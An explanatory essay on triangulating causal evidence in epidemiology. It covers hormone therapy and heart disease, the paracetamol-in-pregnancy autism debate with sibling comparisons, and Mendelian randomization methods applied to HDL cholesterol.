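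For cholesterol, the trials support the idea that duration is the reason. Yang and colleagues cite a collaboration of statin researchers who found that lowering LDL reduced cardiovascular risk by about 14% in the first year and by 20 to 30% in each later year. The mechanism is also plausible, because LDL builds up plaque in the arteries over decades, and statins stabilise and shrink it gradually. Blood pressure drugs mainly relieve mechanical stress on the artery wall, which could explain why their effect appears quickly and then stays steady.

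The 40% figure is still only a rough guide. In Wang's data, each mmol/L of genetically higher LDL raised the odds of new coronary disease by about 50%, so each mmol/L of lower LDL would reduce them by about a third. By that estimate, the effect in the trials is around 60% of the genetic effect. The genetic effect also did not grow between ages 55 and 65, although the effect in the trials grew over a few years. The effect may level off by middle age, or comparing age groups may be a poor way to detect growth.

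The reasoning can also become circular. If researchers multiply genetic estimates by 0.4 and then count the match with trials as agreement between approaches, they are assuming that duration explains the whole gap. If part of the gap came from pleiotropy, where some variants also affect heart disease by a route that bypasses cholesterol, the scaling would hide it.

Differences in the duration of exposure do not always explain why studies disagree. Lawlor and colleagues also examined how a mother's blood glucose in pregnancy affects birthweight. Adjusted cohort analyses gave about 115 g of extra birthweight per 1 mmol/L of glucose, but a trial and a genetic study each gave more than 300 g. The trial covered about the last 11 weeks of pregnancy, the cohorts about the last 12 to 14, and the genetic study the whole of it. If total exposure mattered, the trial should have had the smallest effect,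 but the cohorts did. If late pregnancy were a sensitive period, the genetic study should have had a smaller effect than the other two, but its effect was larger than that in the cohorts.

The authors had already predicted that the trial would exaggerate the effect. Nobody had monitored glucose in its control group, so they had to assume that glucose stayed at its starting level, although it normally rises in late pregnancy. This made the difference in glucose between the groups look too small, and the effect per unit too large. Treating the trial as an outlier restored some support for duration, but they concluded that the question needed more evidence.

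### Hormone therapy after the menopause

A serious mismatch of this kind concerned hormone therapy. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies found a relative risk of coronary disease of 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84) in women taking oestrogen plus progestin, suggesting that the treatment prevented about a third of cases. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of the same combination in more than 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), suggesting that the treatment increased the risk.

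Prentice's *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* gives a later estimate from the trial of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), with 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01) in the first year. The early excess matters because, as Vandenbroucke and Pearce explain, the cohorts mostly followed women who were already taking hormones and had passed the riskiest period. The trial measured the effect of starting hormones, while the cohorts came closer to measuring the effect of still taking them some years later.

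The Nurses' Health Study made this worse by asking about current hormone use every two years. A woman who started hormones soon after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next would have counted as a non-user.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data to match the trial's question. They treated the cohort as a series of trials, each comparing eligible women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up, so the apparent protection had largely gone. They concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement between the cohort and the trial.

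The Women's Health Initiative also ran a cohort alongside its trial, and Prentice describes a similar result there. Once researchers accounted for how long women had been using hormones, the cohort and trial agreed closely on coronary disease. They agreed less well on stroke, where the effect of hormones still looked too favourable in the cohort. Prentice takes this as a sign of remaining bias.

Another trial, in women who already had coronary disease, showed the same change over time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in years four and five. The ratio could fall this way even if hormones never protect the heart. If they cause early heart attacks in the most susceptible women, the women left in the treated group will be less susceptible than those left on placebo. Vandenbroucke and Pearce doubt that this fully explains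 the change.

Another mismatch works in the other direction, so correcting for it would widen the original gap between the trial and the cohorts. The trial compared women by assigned treatment, but almost 40% of those assigned hormones stopped taking them and 9% of the placebo group started. Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues calculate in *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* that assignment to hormones raised the proportion of women who took them for at least a year by 82 percentage points. Dividing the absolute effects of assignment by 0.82 gives the effects of taking hormones, which are 22% larger.

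### Bias or a real difference in effect

Time since menopause makes the hormone studies difficult to compare. Hernán's group estimated a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women who started hormones within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the rest. Hormones may really be safer for younger women, and users in the cohorts had generally started younger than women in the trial. But better-off, healthier women may also have been more likely to choose hormones. *The information in covariate imbalance in studies of hormone replacement therapy* points out that the early studies ignored enormous socioeconomic differences between users and non-users. Either explanation would make hormones look more favourable in the cohorts than in the trial.

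Wolters considers making sure that studies answer the same question perhaps the biggest challenge in triangulation once chance has been ruled out. If effects may differ between populations, a disagreement between studies in different populations does not by itself show that any of them is biased. The same problem affects comparisons designed to expose confounding, because they depend on the causal effect being similar in each setting, as Gutierrez and colleagues note.

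One solution is to change only one thing at a time. Using different approaches in the same population can reveal bias, because the true effect should be the same. The study of glucose and birthweight included such a check among mothers in Bradford. The association was stronger in White British women than in women of Pakistani origin, which could have reflected either confounding or a real difference between the groups. When the researchers adjusted for social position, age, body mass index and number of previous births, the association weakened in White British women but hardly changed in women of Pakistani origin, bringing the two results closer together. This suggests that confounding explained at least part of the difference.

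Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the approach the same and comparing populations within it. Randomization prevents healthier women's preference for hormones from distorting the comparison at any age. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* combines the two Women's Health Initiative hormone trials, one of oestrogen alone and one of combined therapy. The hazard ratio was 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) at 10 to 19 years, and 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) at 20 years or more. This gradient is better evidence for a real difference than any the cohorts provide, although Prentice reports no such pattern in the trial of combined therapy.

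The trials have too little data on women within ten years of menopause to settle the question. Their confidence interval for this group includes both the cohorts' earlier estimate of 0.66 and a modest harm. A larger trial in these women could distinguish between the two, but another cohort study would leave the same doubt about whether women who choose hormones differ from other women in ways that affect their risk.

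## Cohort studies and the comparisons that test them for confounding

The doubt about women who choose hormones applies in some form to every cohort study. Epidemiologists start by adjusting for the differences they have measured. To check whether confounding remains, they can compare siblings, use negative controls, or compare populations in which the confounding differs. The dispute over whether paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism is largely about how far to trust sibling comparisons.

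### What adjustment leaves behind

Suppose that 20% of pregnant women have chronic pain, and that 60% of them take paracetamol, compared with 30% of other women. Suppose also that 3% of children whose mothers have chronic pain are autistic, compared with 1.5% of other children, and that paracetamol has no effect on autism. In that case, a third of the women who take paracetamol have chronic pain, compared with an eighth of those who don't. The risk of autism is 2.0% in exposed children and 1.69% in unexposed children, so confounding alone produces a relative risk of 1.19.

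Adjustment compares like with like. Among children whose mothers have chronic pain, the risk is 3% with or without the drug, and among the rest it is 1.5% with or without it, so the relative risk within each group is 1. With a dozen confounders there would be too few people in each group, so researchers usually fit a regression equation instead:

log(risk) = a + b × exposure + c₁ × chronic pain + c₂ × mother's age + …

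Here b is the difference in log risk between exposed and unexposed people who are alike on everything else in the equation, and e^b is the adjusted relative risk.

Now suppose that medical records mention chronic pain for only half of the women who have it. Among women with no recorded pain, 20% of those who take paracetamol have chronic pain, compared with 7% of those who don't. Adjusting for recorded pain lowers the relative risk only to about 1.10, removing less than half of the bias.

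The sources of residual confounding depend on where the data come from. In dementia research, Gutierrez and colleagues note, medical records describe patients' other illnesses well but rarely include much about their social circumstances, while surveys tend to cover social circumstances well and other illnesses poorly.

Adjusting for more variables can also introduce bias. If paracetamol harmed children partly by lowering their birthweight, adjusting for birthweight would remove part of the real effect from the estimate.

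### Comparing siblings

Members of a family share many unmeasured confounders, such as the parents' income, education and genes. A sibling comparison compares siblings whose mother took a drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Whatever the siblings share, measured or not, cannot explain a difference between them. Siblings inherit different halves of their mother's genes, but which half each child gets is random and unrelated to whether she took the drug in that pregnancy.

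The sibling comparison assumes that nothing else relevant differed between the pregnancies, but the mother had some reason to take the drug in only one of them, perhaps a high fever. Lawlor and colleagues warn that confounders siblings don't share, such as this fever, cause more bias among siblings than among unrelated people. Comparing siblings discards differences in drug use between families, so a larger share of the remaining differences comes from things like fever. In a simple linear model, if the correlation between siblings' exposures is r, the bias from an unshared confounder is 1/(1 − r) times as large as it would be among unrelated people, so a correlation of 0.5 doubles it. The direction of the bias depends on the confounder. A fever that harmed the fetus would make the drug look harmful.

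Random errors in recording the exposure also do more damage, and these push the result toward the null. Let λ be the share of the variation in recorded exposure that is real. Among unrelated people, random error multiplies the estimated effect by λ. Among siblings it multiplies it by

λ(1 − r) / (1 − λr)

If λ is 0.8 and r is 0.5, comparing unrelated people gives 80% of the true effect and comparing siblings gives 67%. If r is 0.8, comparing siblings gives only 44%. An association that disappears among siblings may therefore reflect either family confounding or a real effect hidden by measurement error. Lawlor and colleagues think the design works best when family confounding is strong and siblings resemble each other much more in the confounders than in the exposure.

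One pregnancy can also influence the next, which researchers call carryover. For example, a mother whose first child is autistic may avoid the drug in her next pregnancy. Carryover can bias the result in either direction.

### Negative controls

The accident deaths in the American smoking cohort were a negative control outcome. A negative control exposure works in a similar way. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy and obesity in the child, with the father's smoking as the control. Families in which the father smokes tend to differ from other families in much the same ways as families in which the mother smokes, but his smoking should have little effect in the womb. If his smoking predicts obesity as strongly as hers, confounding probably explains both associations. An effect in the womb becomes more likely if hers is a much stronger predictor.

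This reasoning assumes that both exposures have the same confounding and that the control exposure has no effect of its own. If the father's smoking is less closely tied to poverty than the mother's, the comparison will underestimate the confounding, and her smoking will still look more harmful than it is. If the mother breathes in enough of his smoke to affect the fetus, researchers will mistake a real effect for confounding and underestimate the harm from her own smoking. Negative controls probably underestimate confounding more often than they overestimate it, because two exposures rarely have exactly the same causes.

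Different controls also help test for different confounders. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024), in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, describe a study by Esen and colleagues of whether antidepressants in pregnancy cause attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the child. Besides the usual adjusted analysis, Esen's team looked at fathers' antidepressant use, at siblings, and at mothers who had taken antidepressants before but not during pregnancy. Fathers' use helps test for confounding by the household's circumstances, but is little help in testing for confounding by the mother's own depression. Mothers who stopped the drugs are a better control for this because they also have a history of depression.

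### Comparing populations

If an association is due to confounding, it should change when the confounding changes. Hammerton and Munafò cite a comparison by Sellers and colleagues of two national British cohorts, one born in 1958 and the other in 2000 and 2001. Smoking in pregnancy was more concentrated among disadvantaged families in the later cohort. Its association with low birthweight was about the same in both cohorts, as expected of a causal effect. Its association with hyperactivity was stronger in the later cohort, which suggests confounding.

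The test is sharper where a confounder runs in opposite directions, as social position does for breastfeeding in Britain and Brazil.

Researchers need to have measured everything equally well in both populations. They may also mistake a real difference in effect for confounding and so dismiss a true effect, a risk that also arose with hormone therapy. If the confounding is more similar between the populations than they think, they will mistake a confounded association for a causal one and usually exaggerate the effect. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise checking that the measured confounders differ between the populations.

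### Paracetamol and the Swedish cohort

Paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States and sold there as Tylenol) is the standard treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy because the common alternatives carry known risks. Two meta-analyses of observational studies had found that children exposed to it in the womb were more likely to be diagnosed with autism (a pooled ratio of 1.19 in both) and with ADHD (1.34 and 1.26).

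There was good reason to suspect confounding. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review, cites a study that measured how many genetic variants linked to ADHD each mother carried. For each standard deviation increase in genetic risk, the odds of taking paracetamol in late pregnancy were 11% higher (4 to 18%). Mothers pass half of these variants on to the child. A sibling comparison would remove this kind of confounding, but not confounding by a fever that occurred in only one of the pregnancies.

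Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism*, studied 2,480,797 children born in Sweden from 1995 to 2019. They took data on drug use from midwives' interviews and prescription records made before anyone knew how the children would develop. The table gives their hazard ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Whole cohort, adjusted | Full siblings |
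|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05 to 1.10) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) |

The associations were small in the whole cohort and disappeared among siblings. Brian Lee, who led the study, told The Transmitter "It's not a causal effect" and said the earlier associations were probably due to family confounding (*Acetaminophen use during pregnancy does not increase child's chance of having autism*).

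### The opposite reading

Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 46 studies, of which 27 reported a positive association, 9 none and 4 an inverse one. They judged the evidence consistent with an association and called for immediate steps to advise pregnant women to limit their use of the drug.

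In September 2025 the US administration held a press conference about its investigation into the causes of autism. According to *Acetaminophen Use in Pregnancy and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes* (2026), officials said they had identified acetaminophen use in pregnancy as a potential causal factor. President Trump advised pregnant women not to take the drug.

Prada and colleagues explicitly appealed to triangulation, arguing that three kinds of evidence with different weaknesses agreed: prospective cohorts, studies that measured the drug in samples such as cord blood, and animal experiments. But the first two share their most important weakness, which is confounding by the mother's genes and her reasons for taking the drug. Blood tests avoid errors of memory but not this confounding. The animal experiments avoid it, though it is hard to know what they imply about autism in children.

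The sibling comparisons were the human studies designed to deal with family confounding, and Prada and colleagues gave them low marks. They rated the risk of bias from confounding as low for the main Swedish analysis and probably high for the sibling analysis. Confounding by factors that siblings don't share is a fair reason to mark down the sibling analysis. It's much harder to see why the main analysis deserved the best possible score, given the evidence that mothers' genes affect their use of the drug.

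Negative controls provided a better argument against confounding. Some studies compared paracetamol use during pregnancy with use before or after it, or with use of other painkillers, and the associations persisted. This counts against confounding by a mother's genes or long-standing pain. It does less to rule out confounding by illness during the pregnancy, because a fever in the sixth month could lead a mother to take paracetamol then but would not explain her use a year later.

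### Do sibling comparisons hide a real effect?

Prada and colleagues' most serious criticism of the Swedish study is that much paracetamol use went unrecorded. The midwives asked about medicines in general but not paracetamol specifically, and they recorded it for only 7.5% of pregnancies. About half of pregnant women worldwide take it, and three other Swedish studies found that 56 to 63% did.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If half of the mothers took paracetamol, and all the recorded users really did, then 46% of the children classed as unexposed were in fact exposed. Let R be the true relative risk and q the proportion of supposedly unexposed children who were exposed. With no other bias, the study would find

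observed relative risk = R / (1 − q + qR)

If q is 0.46, a true relative risk of 1.10 would appear as 1.05, which is the Swedish estimate for autism in the whole cohort. Among siblings q would be higher, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy has probably taken it in others. If it were 0.75, the same true effect would appear as 1.02, well within the confidence interval for the sibling comparison. Under-recording alone could therefore produce the Swedish results even if paracetamol really raised the risk by about 10%.

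Under-recording could not easily hide a much larger effect. A true relative risk of 1.30 would appear as 1.14 in the whole cohort, which is above the Swedish interval's upper limit of 1.08. The calculation also assumes that recorded users took no more of the drug than unrecorded ones. If midwives mostly heard about regular use, and regular use were more harmful, under-recording would have hidden less of the effect.

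The other criticisms are weaker. Confounding by factors that siblings don't share can bias a sibling comparison more than an ordinary cohort comparison. But it would hide a harmful effect only if whatever led the mother to take paracetamol in one pregnancy also protected the child, and fever and infection are more likely to harm the child.

Prada and colleagues also argue that sibling comparisons remove shared mediators (steps on the causal path that siblings have in common), and they give oxidative stress as a possible mediator. But if paracetamol caused oxidative stress in one pregnancy, the siblings would differ in that respect, and the comparison would not remove the difference. It would remove only an effect that lasted into the next pregnancy, and the body clears paracetamol within about a day.

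In a Norwegian cohort, Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues (2021), in *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, found that the association between long-term use and ADHD disappeared among siblings. Small numbers limit this result, since by Prada's count only 34 sibling pairs differed in exposure. An earlier analysis of the same cohort had 134 such pairs and found worse development in the exposed sibling. Sibling studies therefore do not all agree, although the earlier analysis used developmental scores rather than diagnoses.

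### The cohorts and reviews since 2025

In March 2026, a study of two million births in Taiwan made birth order the most pressing problem for sibling comparisons. epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that the associations in the full cohort vanished among siblings, as they had in Sweden. But the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 (1.29 to 2.36) when only the older sibling was exposed and 0.74 (0.57 to 0.96) when only the younger was. For ADHD the figures were 1.33 and 0.75. Acetaminophen is very unlikely to harm older siblings and protect younger ones, so these differences probably reflect birth order.

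One possible explanation is that older siblings are k times as likely to be diagnosed, whatever their mothers took. The comparison would then give R × k when the older child was exposed and R/k when the younger was. Multiplying the two results cancels k, and the square root of the product is R. This gives 1.00 for ADHD and 1.14 for autism (interval very roughly 0.9 to 1.4). The method works only if birth order has the same influence in both kinds of family, which nobody has shown. The researchers took the split as a sign of remaining bias and, according to Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD*, considered their results inconclusive at best. The Swedish association with ADHD had also varied with birth order, which Ahlqvist's team attributed to ADHD diagnoses becoming more common over time.

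A Danish study followed in May. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* gives hazard ratios for autism of 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) among 1.5 million children and 1.09 (0.91 to 1.27) among siblings. The sibling estimate was no closer to 1 than the population estimate. The researchers concluded that an increase in risk of more than 12% was unlikely. That seems too confident, because they counted only prescriptions, which 2.1% of the children's mothers had filled, and had no individual data on paracetamol bought over the counter. If half of the mothers took paracetamol, their upper limit of 1.12 would correspond to a true relative risk of about 1.26 under the formula above.

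A Hong Kong study reported in June most directly addresses the complaint about unrecorded use. MIMS's *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring* reports that 43.3% of 708,020 pregnancies had recorded exposure, close to the share of women thought to take the drug. Even if 60% of the mothers took it, only about 29% of the children recorded as unexposed would have been exposed, compared with 57% in Sweden on the same assumption. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD* describes the sibling comparison, which included 124,333 children for autism and 97,285 for ADHD and found no increase in either. Some errors remain because the records missed purchases without a prescription, and a woman with a prescription may not have taken the tablets.

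A Japanese study of about 200,000 children also found no association when it compared siblings. Science News' *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* groups it with the Swedish and Hong Kong studies. The agreement between these three sibling studies is closer to replication than to triangulation, because carryover could affect them all. It still helps answer the criticism about under-recording, because under-recording was far worse in Sweden than in Hong Kong.

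The reviews add less evidence than their number suggests because they draw on many of the same studies. CIDRAP reports that a November 2025 *BMJ* review of nine systematic reviews found no association between prenatal acetaminophen and autism or ADHD. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, describes a later review in which the associations shrank when the researchers focused on the best evidence, though small ones remained in some analyses. Prada and colleagues, by contrast, had found that better studies were more likely to show an association. Much of the difference comes from how the reviews judged study quality. Prada and colleagues' main scores gave every kind of bias equal weight, and they acknowledge that such scores may fail to separate minor flaws from major ones.

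A large effect on autism now looks unlikely, and family confounding is the best explanation for most of the association in the earlier studies. An increase of around 10% is harder to exclude. Researchers could check how much of a real effect the sibling comparison detects by running it on a positive control, such as a drug that is known to harm development and has similar gaps in its records.

In Sweden 1.33% of unexposed children had an autism diagnosis by the age of ten, so a 10% increase would mean about 13 more diagnoses for every 10,000 exposed children. Use of the drug in pregnancy has fallen in the United States since the president's remarks. Any harm this avoids has to be weighed against more untreated fevers, which also pose a risk to the child's brain, and more use of painkillers that are less safe in pregnancy.

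## Mendelian randomization

Every comparison in a cohort study, even one between siblings, depends on why some people were exposed and others were not. Mendelian randomization instead compares people by genetic variants that raise or lower the exposure. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the variants divide people into groups somewhat as a trial does. The variants are inherited at conception, before any disease could influence them, which rules out most reverse causation.

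*Methodological challenges, solution pathways, and future priorities in Mendelian randomization research* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1986 proposal by Martijn Katan, who wanted to find out whether low cholesterol causes cancer or early cancer lowers cholesterol. He suggested studying people who inherit a version of the APOE gene that keeps their cholesterol low from birth. They should get more cancer if low cholesterol causes it, but not if cancer lowers cholesterol.

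### Three conditions for an instrument

Researchers use the variant as an instrument, something that shifts the exposure without being tangled up in the usual confounding. (Changes in the law can serve the same purpose.) A valid instrument meets three conditions:

1. Relevance: the variant is associated with the exposure.
2. Independence: the variant and the outcome share no cause.
3. Exclusion restriction: the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

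*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Woolf and colleagues, 2024) points out that data can verify only the relevance condition. Researchers have to rely on biology and indirect checks for the other two. The biological argument is easiest to make when the variant lies in a gene with a known function, such as the gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. It is much harder to make for an exposure such as years of education, which genes influence by long and mostly unknown routes.

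Applying the result to a treatment requires one more assumption, gene–environment equivalence. The variant must change the exposure in a way comparable to how the treatment changes it, although the two changes usually differ in mechanism, size, timing and duration. The dispute over lifelong and short-term blood pressure reduction was about this assumption.

### The ratio estimate

Let γ be the variant's effect on the exposure and β the effect of one unit of the exposure on the outcome. If the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure, its effect on the outcome, Γ, is the product of the two:

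Γ = βγ, so β = Γ / γ

Income and diet may influence both the exposure and the outcome, but they should be similar on average in people with and without the variant, so they don't distort Γ or γ. The hormone therapy calculation had the same form. It used random assignment as the instrument and divided the effect of assignment by 0.82.

Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, used this method to test whether HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) prevents heart attacks. In cohorts, people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had an odds ratio of 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) for heart attack. About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL by 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that the variant changed LDL cholesterol, triglycerides (another blood fat), blood pressure or body mass index.

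Odds ratios multiply, so the calculation uses their natural logarithms. If the cohort association were causal, the variant should change the log odds of a heart attack by 0.29 × ln(0.62), or −0.139, which is an odds ratio of 0.87. Among 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, the observed odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11). The ratio estimate is therefore

ln(0.99) / 0.29 = −0.010 / 0.29 = −0.035

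or an odds ratio of 0.97 for each standard deviation of HDL. Treating the limits of the interval the same way gives roughly 0.64 to 1.43. So the variant gives no sign of a benefit, but even with more than 116,000 people the interval only just excludes the cohort estimate. Most variants shift an exposure by a small amount, and dividing by a small number magnifies the random error.

Γ and γ can come from different people. In a two-sample study, researchers take γ from one dataset and Γ from another. Both usually come from the published results of genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the whole genome for links with a trait.

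### What can break it

In Zhang's sample of 307 papers on the method's problems and how to solve them, pleiotropy was the most frequent main problem, in 90 of them. If a variant also affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the exposure, and α is the size of that effect, then Γ = βγ + α and the ratio becomes

Γ / γ = β + α / γ

Even a small effect on disease that bypasses the exposure can substantially bias the estimate. Suppose a variant raises the exposure by 0.1 standard deviations and separately raises the log odds of disease by 0.02. An exposure with no effect would then appear to have an odds ratio of e^0.2, or 1.22, per standard deviation. The bias can run in either direction, depending on the signs of the variant's two effects. For HDL, the direction is fairly predictable. One variant near the APOA1 gene raises HDL by 0.05 mmol/L, but it also lowers triglycerides by 0.27 mmol/L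 and LDL by 0.09 mmol/L, and people have 10% fewer heart attacks for each copy they carry. Attributing the whole reduction to HDL would exaggerate its protective effect.

(Geneticists also speak of "vertical" pleiotropy, where a variant affects several things along the same path through the exposure. This does no harm.)

Researchers can also attribute a real effect to the wrong exposure. Variants in the IL6R gene alter inflammatory signalling, which probably affects heart disease, and they also alter levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. An analyst who measured only C-reactive protein could conclude that it causes heart disease, although Burgess and colleagues think it probably doesn't.

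Population stratification is confounding by ancestry, which breaks the independence condition. Suppose a city has two communities of equal size. In one, 40% of people carry a variant and 4% have a disease; in the other, 10% carry it and 2% have the disease. Even if the variant has no effect on the disease, 3.6% of the city's carriers have it, compared with 2.8% of non-carriers, a relative risk of 1.29. If the variant were more common in the healthier community, it would look protective. Researchers therefore adjust for ancestry, as Voight and colleagues did, but adjustment works badly for exposures that depend mainly on culture. Burgess and colleagues give the example of chopstick use. Any variants that predicted chopstick use in a Western population would mostly be markers of ancestry and social circumstances.

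Parents' genes can cause a similar bias. A variant that makes a child likelier to stay in school probably did the same for the parent who passed it on, and an educated parent may also provide more money and a healthier home. The estimated effect of the child's education then includes some of the parent's influence. This usually exaggerates the effect, because parents' education tends to influence a child's health in the same direction as the child's own. Comparing siblings removes this bias and most of the bias from stratification. It also avoids the main weakness of the paracetamol studies, because which sibling inherits the variant is random. But it requires genetic data on many families and gives much wider confidence intervals.

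The direction of the bias from weak instruments depends on whether the study uses one sample or two. In any sample, carriers of the variant will differ slightly from non-carriers by chance, perhaps in income. If the variant barely changes the exposure, these chance differences may account for much of the measured difference in exposure. In a one-sample study, they also shift the outcome, which pulls the estimate toward the confounded cohort result. In a two-sample study, they do not recur in the second dataset, so they act like random measurement error and pull the estimate toward the null.

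The F statistic measures how strongly the variants predict the exposure compared with what chance would produce. The bias is roughly 1/F of the cohort estimate's bias in a one-sample study, and roughly 1/F of the true effect in a two-sample study. If the cohort odds ratio is 0.62, there is no true effect and F is 10, a one-sample study will give an odds ratio of about 0.95, because the fraction applies on the log scale. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, simulated the two-sample case with a true effect of 0.1, and the average estimate was 0.090 when F was 10.7 and 0.095 when F was 20.5.

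Survival can bias Mendelian randomization because people carry their variants from conception, but most studies recruit adults. Suppose half the population is frail, and that frail people have a 20% risk of dementia, compared with 10% for everyone else. A variant raises an exposure that kills 40% of frail carriers before the study begins, but the exposure has no effect on dementia. Frail people then make up 37.5% of the surviving carriers and 50% of the non-carriers, so the risk of dementia is 13.75% in carriers and 15% in non-carriers, and the exposure appears mildly protective against dementia.

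### MR-Egger and the weighted median

With many variants, analysts usually average the separate ratio estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, a method called inverse-variance weighting. Even one invalid variant biases the average unless the errors happen to cancel out. Two popular alternatives allow for invalid variants but make different assumptions about them.

The weighted median takes the middle estimate instead of the average. If five equally precise variants give estimates of 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.7, their average is 0.2 and their median is 0. The method assumes that at least half of the total weight comes from valid variants. The others can be invalid in any way, though in a sample of ordinary size they still pull the median somewhat in their direction.

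MR-Egger, which is adapted from a test for publication bias, allows every variant to be pleiotropic. It plots each variant's effect on the outcome against its effect on the exposure and fits a line that need not pass through zero. Suppose three variants raise the exposure by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the exposure has no effect on the outcome, and each variant raises the outcome by 0.02 through a pathway that bypasses the exposure. The separate ratios are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.07, which all suggest an effect. The fitted line is flat at 0.02, so its slope gives the correct causal effect of zero, and its intercept gives the average pleiotropy.

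MR-Egger assumes that the size of a variant's bypass effect is unrelated to its effect on the exposure. If the bypass effects in this example were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the points would lie on a line through zero with a slope of 0.2, and MR-Egger would show a causal effect with no sign of pleiotropy. This can happen when several variants act through the same confounder.

Bowden and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with no causal effect, so the correct estimate is 0. The table gives the results for 20,000 people and 25 variants, each with a 30% chance of being invalid. An accurate method should find a false effect about 5% of the time.

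| Method | Bypass effects unrelated to variant strength | Bypass effects through a shared confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | Estimate 0.40, false positives 70% | Estimate 0.43, false positives 94% |
| Weighted median | Estimate 0.12, false positives 25% | Estimate 0.43, false positives 84% |
| MR-Egger | Estimate 0.02, false positives 6% | Estimate 0.70, false positives 87% |

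MR-Egger did best when its assumption held and gave the most biased estimate when it didn't. It is also imprecise. When the true effect was 0.1 and the assumption held, MR-Egger detected the effect in only about 7% of simulations, barely above its false-positive rate. A null result from MR-Egger is therefore weak evidence of no effect unless the confidence interval is narrow.

### HDL cholesterol and heart disease

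Besides testing the LIPG variant, Voight's team combined 14 common variants that were associated with HDL but not with LDL or triglycerides. For each standard deviation of genetically higher HDL, the odds ratio for a heart attack was 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), compared with 0.62 in the cohorts. As a positive control, they ran the same analysis for LDL, which trials had already shown to be a cause of heart attacks. The odds ratio was 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), compared with 1.54 in the cohorts, so the method could detect a real effect.

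They also looked at 15 genetic regions linked to HDL one at a time. In six of them, the variant that raised HDL was associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six variants also changed LDL or triglycerides. The other nine showed no clear evidence of protection. This pattern would be expected if the other blood fats were responsible, although the combined estimate is still compatible with HDL reducing the odds of a heart attack by up to a third.

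Bowden and colleagues analysed HDL with a broader set of variants, including many that affect other blood fats. Converted to odds ratios for coronary disease, their results were 0.78 (0.68 to 0.89) by inverse-variance weighting, 0.93 (0.81 to 1.07) by the weighted median and 0.99 (0.79 to 1.24) by MR-Egger. The MR-Egger intercept also indicated pleiotropy. For LDL, all three methods found a harmful effect.

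These results are less consistent than they look. An unweighted median of the same HDL variants gave 0.77, which agrees with the suspect average. Many of the variants also affect LDL and triglycerides roughly in proportion to their effect on HDL, so MR-Egger's assumption is doubtful. Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) estimated the effects of HDL, LDL and triglycerides together in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, and concluded that HDL might be protective after all. On their own, statistical corrections for pleiotropy would be fairly weak evidence against a protective effect of HDL. The trials and the variants that seem to affect HDL alone are better evidence.

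Keene, Price and colleagues, in *Effect on cardiovascular risk of high density lipoprotein targeted drug treatments*, combined 39 trials with 117,411 patients. The trials tested niacin, fibrates and CETP inhibitors, all of which raise HDL. According to an NEJM summary for doctors, none of the drugs reduced deaths from all causes, deaths from coronary disease, or strokes. Patients not taking statins had fewer nonfatal heart attacks on niacin (odds ratio 0.7) or fibrates, but niacin also lowers triglycerides, so HDL may not be the reason. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* recounts that adding niacin to a statin raised HDL by 14 to 20% with no effect on cardiovascular events.

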